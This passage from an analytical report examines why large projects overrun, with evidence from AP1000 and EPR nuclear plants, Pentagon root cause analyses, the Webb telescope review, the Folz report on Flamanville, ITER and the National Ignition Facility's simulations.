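| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | August 2005 | about 4 years | 17.7 years | €3 billion | about €11 billion | about 270% |
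| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | December 2007 | about 4.5 years | 17 years, to grid connection | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion | 300% |
| Taishan, China (EPR) | November 2009 | about 4 years | 9.1 years | 50 billion yuan | 85 billion yuan | 70% |
| Hinkley Point C, UK (EPR) | December 2018 | 7 years | 11–12 years, expected | £18 billion | £35 billion | 94% |

The AP1000 dates and costs come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy. The 3.5 years for the Chinese plants is a 2006 estimate for the design in general. The higher figure for Vogtle includes payments by Westinghouse, which went bankrupt in 2017 while building both American plants. Summer's owners had spent over $9 billion when they abandoned the project in August 2017.

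The Taishan costs are the ones Liu gave at the Belfer Center. The transcript lists them in dollars, but the amounts make sense only in yuan. The final cost of Olkiluoto 3 is a press estimate, because Areva had sold the plant at a fixed price and had to bear much of the loss itself. Most of the increases include some inflation. The Chinese totals also include interest, which the Vogtle and Flamanville totals leave out.

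Hinkley Point C is still under construction, and its estimated cost has risen repeatedly. In 2016, EDF, the French state-owned utility building it, planned to start the first reactor at the end of 2025. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C delayed until at least 2026* gives a cost of £23 billion after the pandemic, and its *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost* gives £31–34 billion in January 2024. According to BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026), EDF now expects to spend £35 billion and start the reactor in 2030. Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* reports that the £35 billion is in 2015 prices and that EDF blamed the latest year of delay on electrical and mechanical installation.

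### Delays that every plant shared

None of these plants kept to its schedule. A simple way to divide up the delay is to attribute the part common to every build to the design, and the rest to the country.

Haiyang 1 had the shortest delay of the completed AP1000 plants, at 5.6 years, while Vogtle 3 was about 6.8 years late. If the shortest delay is attributed to the design, the design would account for 82% of Vogtle 3's delay. Among the EPRs, Taishan 1 was about 5 years late and Olkiluoto 3 almost 14, so the design would account for less than 40% of the Finnish delay. By the same calculation for cost, the AP1000 design would account for 36–45% of Vogtle's overrun, based on Sanmen's 54% overrun, and the EPR design for about a quarter of the overruns in Finland and France.

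These shares differ too widely to support a firm conclusion. The method also has a more basic fault, because the plants had more in common than the physics of the design.

- The plan itself was optimistic. Chinese builders normally need five to six years for a reactor of a familiar design, so a promise of 3.5 years for a new one was at least 1.5 years too short before anything went wrong. That part of the delay has a cognitive cause.
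- Builders in both countries started before the AP1000 design was complete. Spangler and colleagues describe thousands of late changes at the American sites, and an audit of Summer by the engineering company Bechtel found that the drawings were often impossible to build from. Finishing the design first would have been possible without any new knowledge of physics in many of these cases.
- Safety standards changed after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, and all four Chinese AP1000s were then under construction. Spangler and colleagues list the response to the accident among the reasons that Sanmen cost more than expected, along with design modifications, dearer equipment and changes to import taxes.

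The delay that all the plants shared is therefore an upper limit on the physical part at best.

Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret, because later builders can learn from earlier ones. Taishan started four years after Olkiluoto and two years after Flamanville, so part of its speed may come from learning from their mistakes rather than from Chinese institutions. But the order of construction does not seem to be the main reason. Hinkley Point C started nine years after Taishan and will take at least two years longer to build, and Vogtle started four years after Sanmen and also took longer. These two cases suggest that the country matters a good deal, even after allowing for what builders learn from one another.

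National regulators also changed the designs. The NRC required the AP1000 to withstand the impact of an aircraft, so Westinghouse strengthened the plant for the American market, while Sanmen and Haiyang kept the original version. Southern Company, Vogtle's lead owner, had to request more than 180 licence amendments during construction. In Britain, EDF has said that local rules forced it to make about 7,000 changes to the EPR, which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete than at Flamanville. EDF has an interest in blaming the regulator, but the changes mean that Hinkley Point C is not simply a copy of the French plant, and the cost of the extra concrete comes from regulation rather than the original design.

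Comparing the plants by cost and by construction time gives different results partly because a day of delay costs more in some countries than in others. Sanmen took nine years and cost $7.3 billion including interest, or about $3,200 per kilowatt, while Vogtle took ten years and cost about $11,000 per kilowatt before interest. Delay adds to what the owner pays for supervisors, idle crews and loans, all of which are cheaper in China. A design fault that delays both plants by a year will therefore add much more to the cost of the American one. The effects of design and country multiply, as do those of the redesign and the slow licensing in the hypothetical plant.

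### Faults that crossed borders

The clearest physical problem in the AP1000 was the four reactor coolant pumps that drive water through each reactor's core. Each pump shares a sealed casing with its motor, so there is no shaft seal to leak, and the pumps were larger than any earlier ones of this kind in a power station. During factory tests in the United States, a piece broke off an impeller blade in a pump for Sanmen. The manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, had to redesign and retest the pumps, and Spangler and colleagues cite this as one cause of delay in China.

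The same company supplied the pumps for the American plants, but Vogtle's builders needed theirs later, when the manufacturer had largely solved the problem. Vogtle still took as long as Sanmen. Two plants of the same design can therefore have similar delays for different reasons, and inferring a common cause from the shared delay would wrongly attribute lost time at Vogtle to the pumps.

The impeller fault was physical, because nobody could have known how the impeller would behave without running a pump of that size. If Westinghouse had finished testing the pumps before its customers poured concrete, it would have lost some factory time and a few pumps, but no plant would have been waiting for them. By the root cause test, most of the resulting delay was institutional, because it came from the decision to build before the tests were complete.

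Two faults in the EPR appeared only when engineers ran the plants. During tests at Olkiluoto 3, the surge line vibrated too much, and engineers had to add damping. This pipe connects the main cooling loop to the tank that controls its pressure, and its vibration also concerned the builders of other EPRs. Then in 2021 the operator of Taishan 1 shut the reactor down for about a year after some fuel rods leaked. EDF traced the damage to wear in the parts that hold the rods in place. The flow of water through the core had made the wear worse, and EDF strengthened fuel assemblies for Flamanville 3.

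Both problems are good examples of physical causes, because engineers had models of the flow that did not predict them. They had little effect on construction, though. The vibration took months to fix, whereas Olkiluoto 3 was almost 14 years late, and the fuel damage occurred after Taishan had been running for more than two years. Taishan's lost year of operation was a performance shortfall, which the cost and schedule figures do not include. Flamanville's many years of delay had other causes, including faulty welds, which an official French inquiry examined.

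### How far to trust the Chinese costs

The first EPR and the first AP1000 to produce electricity were both in China. Power Magazine reports that Taishan 1, the EPR, joined the grid on 29 June 2018 and Sanmen 1, the AP1000, the next day. Any comparison between countries depends heavily on Chinese figures, which no independent body has audited.

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete set of construction costs. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China they halved by the early 2000s and have been mostly stable since. Liu collected the figures from news reports, statistical yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that companies must file with the government. These usually give the total investment, so he removed interest at an assumed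 3.5% a year, adjusted for inflation and converted the result to dollars. He tried to use final costs rather than estimates. Liu and colleagues advise caution when comparing cost levels between countries, because exchange rates and inflation differ.

Western cost figures can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues charted Flamanville 3 at $4 per watt, the bottom of a $4 to $8.62 range published while the plant was unfinished. They later noted that the French Court of Auditors put the overnight cost at more than $10 per watt in 2025.

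Construction times are easier to check than costs, because a reactor's first concrete and its connection to the grid are public events. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as reactors in France or the United States. Even if the reported Chinese costs were 30% too low, the plants would still be much cheaper than Vogtle.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low costs mainly to China replacing imported parts and labour with its own. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes and ring cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a higher share of domestic content by contract value had lower costs, and the linear correlation was strong. But companies publish the share themselves and regard a high one as an achievement, so they have a reason to overstate it. Domestic content also rose over the same years as China standardised its designs and put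 more reactors on each site, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the three.

The cost of the Hualong One, a Chinese reactor of the same generation as the AP1000, supports the view that the country matters. The reactor costs about $2 per watt in China, but Liu reports that it costs twice as much in Pakistan. The design and the supplier are the same, so the extra cost must come from the site, the workforce, the financing or the lack of a local supply chain.

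Planners expect new Chinese reactors to cost about the same as those already running. Yicai Global's *China Approves 10 New Nuclear Reactors Worth Over USD27 Billion* puts the cost of each unit of about 1,200 megawatts at just over 20 billion yuan, or roughly $2,250 per kilowatt. These estimates were made at approval, and Sanmen's final cost was 54% above its early estimate.

### How much of Vogtle's cost came from being first

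Vogtle was the first AP1000 plant in the United States and the first new American reactor project in decades. Spangler and colleagues attribute the unfinished design and the factories' inexperience with the modules to the project being first of a kind. They attribute the loss of suppliers and a workforce that had never built a reactor to the long gap since the last project, and these problems would have affected an old design too.

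Shirvan (2024), in *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, examined Vogtle's overrun item by item to identify costs that would probably not recur. He estimates that the next plant's overnight cost could be up to 40% lower than Vogtle's. Inexperienced staff, a new licensing process and the incomplete design account for 65% of that saving. Late supplies, general learning and Westinghouse's bankruptcy account for most of the rest.

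| Case | Overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Vogtle, as built | $11,000 |
| Vogtle, if built again at 2024 prices with the same difficulties | $15,000 |
| Next two reactors at the Vogtle site | $8,300–10,375 |
| Nth-of-a-kind plant | $4,625 |

The next plant would cost 31% to 45% less than the $15,000, and the nth plant 69% less. The main items on Shirvan's list are institutional, except for the incomplete design, which is partly a matter of poor planning. Physical discoveries are not listed separately, though they may explain some of the design changes and the learning. His upper estimate for the next plant, $10,375, includes a 25% allowance for the unpredictability of very large projects, so he does not expect that plant to be free of overruns either.

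These projections have risen. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT* reports an earlier estimate from the same university of $4,300 per kilowatt for the next AP1000 and $2,900 for the tenth. The later figures are higher partly because of inflation and because Shirvan added the owner's costs, but the estimate for the next plant still nearly doubled before construction began.

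Spangler and colleagues project a similar decline. In their moderate scenario, the second, third and fourth American plants would cost $10,000, $7,800 and $6,200 per kilowatt and take 7, 6 and 5.5 years. They call the projections academic and not suitable for investors. They also say they want to change the narrative about the cost of new reactors, and three of them work for the private company Alva Energy, so the figures come from experts with a stake in the result.

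Construction in China provides better evidence. Builders there have started a second series of reactors based on the AP1000, including the CAP1000, a version with more than 80% Chinese content. The average time from first concrete to each construction milestone was 48% shorter than in the first series and varied less between plants. The first unit of a larger model, the CAP1400, reached the grid less than five and a half years after work began in 2019, even though it was the first of its kind. The institutions were much the same as before, so the improvement suggests that being first added about four years to Sanmen and Haiyang. Some of the gain may come from changes other than experience, such as pumps redesigned for the Chinese grid and parts that no longer had to be imported. Most of the second series is also unfinished, and new faults tend to appear in the last stages, when engineers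 test the whole plant.

Liu found little learning in older Chinese reactors, which seems to conflict with these results. In his regressions, construction firms built the structures faster as they gained experience, but were slower to install equipment, which differed between models and grew more complex. When two units were built together, the second had no significant advantage. But the first units of new designs took much longer than the rest. The two results fit together if most of the benefit of experience comes in one step, when builders have corrected the drawings and found working suppliers, and little comes from later repetition.

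The savings projected for the next AP1000 may not materialise, because they depend on problems solved at Vogtle staying solved. In the American plants that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, later copies cost more because rules, crews and drawings kept changing. Builders can recover the cost of being first only if the same people, suppliers and rules are still in place for the second plant. Vogtle's last reactor started commercial operation in April 2024, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a long gap before the next project would lose much of what Vogtle's workers learned.

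## Official inquiries into failed and late projects

Comparing reactors of the same design built in different countries can show that one country's builders took years longer than another's, but not which decisions caused the delay. Governments and owners appoint inquiries to identify those decisions. Investigators can read contracts, minutes and internal estimates that statistical studies don't contain, and can question the people who wrote them. They use this evidence to trace how each event contributed to the next, and choose how far back to go.

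The US Navy's Remote Minehunting System shows how an inquiry's findings depend on where investigators stop tracing causes. According to the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016), the Navy cancelled the system in March 2016, with 10 of 54 planned vehicles built, because the vehicles were unreliable. The report traces the unreliability to ageing test vehicles, obsolete technology and the system's complexity, and traces those problems to a decision to put an immature laboratory prototype into production. An investigator who stopped there could blame immature technology. An earlier inquiry, in 2010, went one step further and blamed the programme office for insisting on a "build-to-print" contract, under which the contractor builds to the drawings and the government is responsible for the design. The investigators could also have asked why the office wanted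 that contract, since nothing in the evidence forced them to stop there.

### The causes listed in American defence law

Since 1983, the Nunn–McCurdy Act has set limits on growth in the unit cost of American weapons. As McNicol explains in *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, the Secretary of Defense must notify Congress when a programme exceeds a limit, and must recertify the programme if it exceeds a higher, "critical" limit of 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original. The *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* made a root cause analysis compulsory, and the Pentagon set up an office to do this work.

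Title 10 of the U.S. Code lists seven possible causes for the analysts to consider and allows them to consider others. The Department of Defense published a count of the causes for 21 programmes examined since 2010, including five it examined at its own discretion. The middle column groups the causes by the definitions used so far.

| Cause named in the law | Kind of cause | Times found |
|---|---|---|
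| Poor performance by government or contractor managers | Institutional | 10 |
| Unrealistic baseline estimates of cost or schedule | Cognitive | 6 |
| Changes in the quantity bought | Institutional | 4 |
| Unanticipated design, engineering, manufacturing or integration problems | Physical, at least in part | 3 |
| Unrealistic performance expectations | Cognitive | 2 |
| Immature technology, or excessive manufacturing or integration risk | Between physical and cognitive | 2 |
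| Inadequate or unstable funding | Institutional | 0 |
| Other | Unclear | 6 |

The analysts made 33 findings, and at most five of them were physical. That is a small share for fighters, satellites and destroyers, which often contain more new technology than a power station. But the categories do not cleanly separate physical causes from others. An "unanticipated" problem may be one that nobody could have foreseen or one that nobody looked for. Physical surprises may also have been counted as poor management, the largest category. Nine of its ten findings involved systems engineering, the work of turning requirements into parts that function together, and two of those nine concerned attributes of the whole system, such as its weight or reliability.

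A cut in quantity can push a program over the unit-cost limit without any technical trouble. Suppose a missile costs 1,000 to develop and 10 apiece to make. If the army buys 50 instead of 100, the cost of each rises from 20 to 30, or by 50%. In 2014 the Navy's Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb, breached the limit this way because the Navy stopped at 3,185 bombs instead of the planned 7,000 after more effective weapons became available. *Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses* (Bliss, 2017), a briefing by the director of the Pentagon office, sets two conditions for calling such a cut a root cause. The reason for the cut must be outside the control of the people who run acquisition, and other cost growth must not have been enough to cause the breach by itself. In about half the cases, the reason was within their control. Some cuts were made because unit costs had already risen.

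Bliss also traces unrealistic estimates to faulty assumptions rather than faulty arithmetic. His example is an aircraft with vertical lift. Its planners assumed that the prototype was nearly ready for production, so they expected its weight to grow less than is usual for tactical aircraft and planned to develop and build the aircraft at the same time. If the weight then grows, the cause falls under the law's category of unrealistic estimates. It is a cognitive cause because the usual growth was on record, although how much weight this aircraft would gain was still a physical unknown.

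Investigators who studied the same programmes classified the causes differently. In March 2010 the Pentagon office asked RAND to examine four programmes (a destroyer, a fighter, an attack helicopter and a communications satellite) within 60 days. The resulting volume, *Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 1* (Blickstein, Boito and colleagues, 2011), names inflation and trouble with programme funding among the root causes of all four. All four are in the Pentagon's table, where the count for funding is zero. The office probably regarded the funding trouble as a symptom, since Bliss describes telling root causes from symptoms as the main difficulty of the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, a survey of 14 of the analyses, used different categories again. Its most frequent causes included unrealistic schedules and evolving requirements,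 neither of which the law lists separately.

These analyses are still far more informative than the Pentagon's routine cost reports to Congress, which sort cost growth under accounting headings such as "engineering" (the design changed) and "estimating" (someone corrected an earlier figure). These headings don't identify causes. If a pump cracks in a test and engineers specify a stronger one, the extra cost goes under "engineering", even if a simple calculation would have predicted the crack. If the design stays the same but an unfamiliar alloy takes twice as long to machine, the extra cost goes under "estimating", even if nobody could have predicted the delay. A reader who takes "engineering" to mean physical causes and "estimating" to mean cognitive ones would misclassify both cases.

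### The 2010 panel on the Webb telescope

In June 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, asked for an independent review of the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA appointed a panel led by John Casani, an engineer at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The panel spent about four weeks on interviews and documents and finished in October. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) puts the likely cost at $6.5 billion and the earliest launch in September 2015. That was 27% more expensive and 15 months later than the project's April plan, which had a cost of $5.1 billion and a launch in June 2014.

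The panel blamed "budgeting and program management, not technical performance". According to CBS News, Casani told reporters that the two root causes were that the project had presented a budget that was too low and that NASA headquarters had not spotted the error. Both dated from the Confirmation Review of July 2008, at which NASA commits to a cost and a launch date.

The project's budget at the review matched the figures in a presidential budget request published that February, so nobody had made a new bottom-up estimate. The budget left out the cost of problems that the team had already listed and priced. It showed spending falling by 16% in the following year, although spending on space projects normally keeps rising after the preliminary design. Reserves for that year were 17% of the project's budget, below the 25% that the responsible NASA centre required. The panel concluded that the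 project had no chance of meeting the plan, although NASA's managers had put the chance at 70%.

According to the panel, the project was short of money in the years after the review, so it put off work to stay within each year's budget. Deferred work costs two to three times as much, because other tasks have to wait for it, and the extra cost used up the next year's reserves. Headquarters received a "red" rating on cost in seven of the nine following quarters, blamed the contractor and added money in small amounts.

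The panel tested its account by adding to the 2008 budget only the cost of problems the project had already recorded, plus 25% reserves. This limits hindsight by excluding anything managers learned later. The corrected budget was $341 million above the one NASA had approved. NASA's independent cost office had prepared an estimate for the review that was $643 million above the approved budget. By 2010 the expected cost had grown by about $1.5 billion, so even the independent estimate would have covered only about two fifths of the growth. Deferral may account for much of the rest, but the panel took its factor of two to three from general experience and did not measure it on Webb.

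The verdict also depends on which period the panel examined. The panel acknowledged that poor decisions and funding problems had burdened the project before 2008, but it concentrated on what followed the review. The estimate was $2 billion when Northrop Grumman won the main contract in 2002, according to *NASA's Space Telescope Cost Overruns May Imperil Other Projects*. Roughly two thirds of the increase between 2002 and 2010 therefore came before the period that the panel examined closely. In those earlier years, by the panel's account, NASA struggled with several cutting-edge technologies that took longer and cost more than forecast. The finding that technical performance was not the problem applies to the remaining third of the increase.

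The panel's estimates can be compared with what happened later, which is possible for few inquiries. The panel had estimated a minimum cost of $6.5 billion, provided the project received about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. A year later NASA set a new baseline of $8.8 billion, and the telescope launched in December 2021, more than six years after the panel's date. The panel had warned that unlikely mishaps, such as a damaged sunshield, could each delay the project by months, and that a year's delay would cost about $300 million. GAO reported faults during assembly and testing. The 2008 budget was clearly defective, but correcting it and reorganising the project did not make the rest of the work predictable.

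### The Folz report on Flamanville 3

In June 2019 the French economy minister asked the utility EDF to commission an independent audit of its EPR reactor at Flamanville, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. EDF's chairman appointed Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) drew on EDF's internal documents, about 70 interviews, and visits to Flamanville and to the completed EPRs at Taishan in China.

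When Folz reported in October 2019, EDF expected Flamanville-3 to cost €12.4 billion and take more than 15 years, instead of the planned €3.3 billion and 54 months. The Court of Audit later put the cost at €19.1 billion, including €4.2 billion in financial costs, according to Enerdata's *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)*.

Folz called the first estimate unrealistic at best, citing figures EDF already had when it promised 54 months. EDF's previous new design, at Chooz, had taken 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading. The last reactor of that series took 98 months, and the first of an earlier series had entered service after 100. EDF had extrapolated the cost from the Chooz design, although the EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete and was much more complex. This part of the overrun has a cognitive cause, because EDF could have corrected the estimate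 from its own records.

Folz also published EDF's attempt to break down the cost increase by type, based on an estimate of about €10.5 billion. The last column combines the other two, weighted by the size of each increase.

| Type of extra cost | Supply and construction contracts (€2.8 billion to €8.35 billion) | Engineering (€0.5 billion to €2.15 billion) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger quantities and added items | 35% | 27% | 33% |
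| New regulatory demands | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind costs | 38% | 9% | 31% |

Folz warned that the cost breakdown in EDF's table was imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. The table also has no line for management, the subject of most of his report. Until 2015 the project had no full-time director. Engineers had barely begun the detailed design when EDF approved the project. They eventually needed more than 20 million hours instead of 5 million, and made about 4,500 design changes. The last French reactor before Flamanville had started construction 16 years earlier, and many of the firms involved had lost their skills. The table includes the resulting costs under quantities, delay and mishaps.

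The 31% for mishaps and first-of-a-kind costs includes failures of workmanship and supervision, so it is not the physical share. In Folz's list of incidents, builders left out steel ties that the drawings required, and inspectors passed faulty welds on the brackets of the main crane, which caused more than a year's delay. He also did not think the technology was especially new. Apart from the "core catcher", a structure that would hold molten fuel after a severe accident, the main novelties were already working in German reactors and were new only to EDF and the French regulator.

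The problem with the reactor vessel's lid comes closest to having a physical cause. The Creusot forge made the lid's steel dome in 2006, and a full test would have destroyed it. Areva, the manufacturer, and the safety authority discussed until 2011 how to prove the dome's quality under new rules on pressure equipment, while Areva went on machining and welding it. At the end of 2014, tests on a similar dome revealed zones with too much carbon, which can weaken steel. By then the vessel stood in the reactor building. After some 1,700 tests and measurements on three sacrificial domes, the safety authority accepted the lid in 2017, but only until 2024. As with the AP1000's pumps, testing revealed the problem, but much of the cost arose because the tests came so late. Had the parties agreed on the tests in 2006, they would have found the excess carbon at the loss of only one or two domes.

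Folz criticised EDF even though he worked for its chairman, Jean-Bernard Lévy. Lévy had taken over only in late 2014, however, so earlier managers had made most of the decisions that Folz criticised. Fluchère (2019), a former director of an EDF power station, says in *Les cinq maux de l'EPR* that he agrees with Folz on every point, but his emphasis differs. Two of his five ills are the policies of Areva's former head and the safety regulator with its new rules. Folz had judged that most regulatory changes, including those after Fukushima, did not greatly affect the project, with the exception of the rules on pressure equipment.

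### ITER's revised schedule

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. Its 2016 plan scheduled the first plasma, a brief test of the machine, for December 2025 and operation with the fusion fuels deuterium and tritium for 2035. In July 2024 the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced that research would start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. The start of operation is thus delayed by nine years and deuterium-tritium operation by four. The two delays differ mainly because the new plan drops the early test and starts with a more complete machine. A percentage cost overrun would mean little, because the members supply most parts in kind and do not report their cost.

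Barabaschi's organisation blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before. The edges of the steel sectors that form the vacuum vessel deviated from their specified shape, which made them hard to weld together on site. The thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets, had cooling pipes that cracked and leaked. Investigators traced the cracks to chlorine trapped near the pipe welds during manufacture. Workers had to lift an assembled section of the vessel back out of the pit for repairs.

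Chlorine has been known for decades to cause cracks in stressed stainless steel. The shield's defect was therefore at least as much a lapse in cleaning and inspection as a discovery, even though the component was the first of its kind. The distorted edges are harder to classify. Welding always distorts thick steel, but a factory may learn how much it distorts a piece of this size and shape only by making one. The 2016 schedule also had a cognitive or political fault, since it was close to the earliest date that seemed technically possible and left little margin for any defect.

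This explanation deserves less weight than the findings of the other two inquiries, because managers gave it to the governments that pay them. Barabaschi took charge in 2022, after the defective parts had arrived. The pandemic and unprecedented components are also the causes that reflect least on anyone still in post.

### Auditors and academics

*Academics and Auditors* (2009), by the planning scholar Matti Siemiatycki, compares how government auditors and academics explained cost overruns on transport projects. Auditors mostly pointed to technical and managerial faults, such as weak project control and changes of scope, while academics gave more weight to politics, incentives and psychology.

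Auditors and academics see different evidence. An auditor works through the files of one project and can prove that a manager skipped a risk review, but can seldom prove that a forecaster understated a cost on purpose. An academic with hundreds of projects and only two figures for each can show that estimates are too low on average, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues did, but learns nothing about welds or drawings. Auditors also answer to a parliament or ministry and have to recommend something the agency can do, so they would find it awkward to conclude that the ministers reading their reports had wanted a low estimate. Academics can say so at little risk, and journals reward a general theory more than a list of mishaps.

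Neither auditors nor researchers have much incentive to emphasise physical causes. An auditor who decides that nobody could have foreseen a problem has no recommendation to make, and one project's corroded pipe adds little to a general theory of overruns. Contractors and project managers have the opposite bias, because an unforeseeable problem excuses them. Physical causes may therefore be underreported in official inquiries, which cite few of them, and are probably overreported in press statements, which cite many.

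### The projects that nobody investigates

Inquiries start with a failure, so they almost never examine a project that went well. Of 189 major American weapon programmes between 1997 and mid-2016, 58 exceeded a cost limit and 131 never did. The law does not require a root cause analysis of those 131. The Pentagon found poor management in 10 of the 21 programmes it studied. If investigators would have found it as often in programmes that kept to their budgets, poor management does not explain which ones overran. Investigators also know that the programme failed, so they look for bad decisions and can recognise which warnings mattered. Webb's red ratings look damning now, but the panel did not say how many other NASA projects had similar ratings and recovered.

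Case studies of individual programmes can miss the effect of scarce money, which shows up only in comparisons of programmes that started in different years. The Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System 2015* (2015) summarises work that compared programmes by the budget climate in which they set their baselines. Unit costs grew by about 30% in programmes that started when money was tight and about 10% in the others. Yet the root cause analyses did not identify funding as a cause in any of the 21 programmes. Both results could be right if scarce money leads sponsors to promise too much for too little, because an investigator would then find an unrealistic estimate or a struggling manager rather than the budget pressure behind it. Webb fits this pattern, since a tight budget was one reason that its reserves were low in the first years.

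## Physical facts discovered only by building and testing

Official inquiries rarely examine physical causes in depth, so the best evidence comes from projects whose scientists and engineers measured what had gone wrong. Four such projects are a laser fusion facility, a magnetic fusion machine, a particle collider and an airliner. All but the airliner were publicly funded research machines, and like the Webb telescope, they went well beyond earlier practice.

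### Three classes of physical surprise

Physical surprises differ in what engineers would have needed to avoid them.

- Some follow from known laws that are too costly to compute. Engineers can write down the equations for a turbulent flow, for example, but solving them in enough detail may take more computing power than anyone has.
- Some follow from known laws with unknown inputs. The calculation is manageable, but it depends on the strength of a material, an impurity in the feedstock or the ground under a foundation, and nobody has measured it. The impurities and corrosion in RAND's chemical plants belong here.
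- Some involve behaviour outside any tested regime. A machine reaches a pressure, size or duration at which nobody has observed the material or process, so engineers can't be sure that their equations and approximations still apply.

Faster computers help when solving the equations takes too much computation, and a small experiment can often supply a missing input. But behaviour under untested conditions may appear only in the finished machine.

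A surprise may have been predictable from the knowledge and data available when the designers froze the design. If it was not, a modest test might have revealed it, as with the AP1000's pumps, or perhaps only the finished machine could have.

### What the National Ignition Facility was expected to do

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses the world's most energetic laser to compress fusion fuel. Its 192 beams enter a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum and heat the walls until they emit X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer, or ablator, of a capsule about 2 millimetres across, and the recoil drives the rest inwards, squeezing a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the hot spot at the centre becomes hot and dense enough, fusion there releases helium nuclei (alpha particles) that heat the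 surrounding fuel, and the burn spreads. Ignition means the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

Physicists had expected ignition at energies that NIF could reach. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) cites a prediction of 1 megajoule (MJ), about half of what the laser can deliver. According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, models based on years of lower-energy experiments predicted that 1.8 MJ would be enough. The National Ignition Campaign, which ran the first three years of experiments, aimed for ignition by the end of September 2012 if possible.

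The National Ignition Campaign did not come close to achieving ignition by its deadline. Four months before that deadline, outside experts praised the laser, the instruments and the targets, and blamed the shortfall on capsules that did not behave as the simulations had predicted, according to the Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012).

| Quantity | Required or assumed in the design | Found by mid-2012 |
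|---|---|---|
| Ignition threshold factor, a combined score for yield and compression | 1.0 for a yield of 1 MJ | 0.1 |
| Fuel's areal density, the mass per unit area around the hot spot | 100% of the requirement | 85% |
| Pressure at peak compression | 100% of the requirement | 33–50% |
| Implosion speed | 370 km/s | yield fell sharply above 300 km/s |
| Ablator left when it starts to mix harmfully with the fuel | 0.28 mg | 0.40 mg |

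Frenje (2012) reported that performance had improved about 50-fold since the first shot in September 2010, but neutron yields, which measure how much fusion took place, were still 3 to 10 times lower than expected.

### Why the simulations were wrong

According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the campaign's planners set specifications for the laser and targets knowing that they did not fully understand ignition or know every material property, and they designed experiments to remove these uncertainties. Installing and checking the equipment for those experiments took about half of the campaign's three years.

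One gap between simulation and experiment came mostly from an inaccurate equation of state (the relation between pressure, density and temperature) for the plastic ablator. Physicists had to reduce the X-ray drive in their simulations by as much as 60% to match the motion of the capsule. Shortly before the review, they adopted a better equation of state, and the correction fell to about 20%. Experiments on the plastic alone could in principle have supplied that equation before the campaign, but the remaining 20% had no agreed explanation.

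In *Detailed implosion modeling of deuterium-tritium layered experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012) simulated seven of that year's shots after they had been fired. They adjusted the X-ray drive until the simulated capsule imploded at the measured speed and time, then added the measured roughness of each capsule and fuel layer. The simulations matched the compression and the size of the hot spot reasonably well, but the measured neutron yield averaged only 8% of the simulated yield, or 16% when the simulations left out heating by alpha particles.

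The researchers then looked for changes that would lower the simulated yield. Making the capsule five times rougher than measured gave the right yield, but the simulated shell broke apart and no longer compressed the fuel enough. Putting about 1,000 nanograms of ablator into the central gas also gave the right yield, but the simulation then no longer matched other measurements. Physicists needed so many kinds of instrument partly because a wrong explanation can easily fit one number.

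Small flaws matter because they grow roughly exponentially as the capsule implodes. For a bump that grows a thousandfold, the exponent is about 6.9 (e^6.9 ≈ 1,000). If the estimate of that exponent is 10% too low, the real bump will be about twice as large as predicted. A modest error in the drive or the material data can therefore make a yield prediction badly wrong.

Simulating every flaw directly was not feasible. Clark and colleagues ran one three-dimensional simulation of a whole capsule with 100 million zones, which took 2 million processor hours. It could resolve up to 50 ripples around the capsule, but some known surface bumps require about 500. Halving the size of the zones gives eight times as many and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the computing time rises about 16-fold. Resolving features ten times finer would multiply it by about 10,000, to 20 billion processor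 hours, or more than two years on a machine with a million processors. Programmers can avoid much of this by using fine zones only where they need them, but they must first know where that is.

Designers underestimated the effect of the tent, the thin plastic film that holds the capsule in place. In 2012 Clark and colleagues represented it in simulations by slightly thickening the ablator where the film touched it, and the results suggested that it had a very minor effect on the final shape. Later experiments showed that the tent disturbed the implosion much more than expected, and that the X-rays were less even than assumed. According to *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin 2015), the best two-dimensional simulations of a shot fired on 21 March 2012 had predicted 15 times the measured yield. A three-dimensional simulation that included the effects of the tent and the uneven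 X-rays came within a factor of 1.5.

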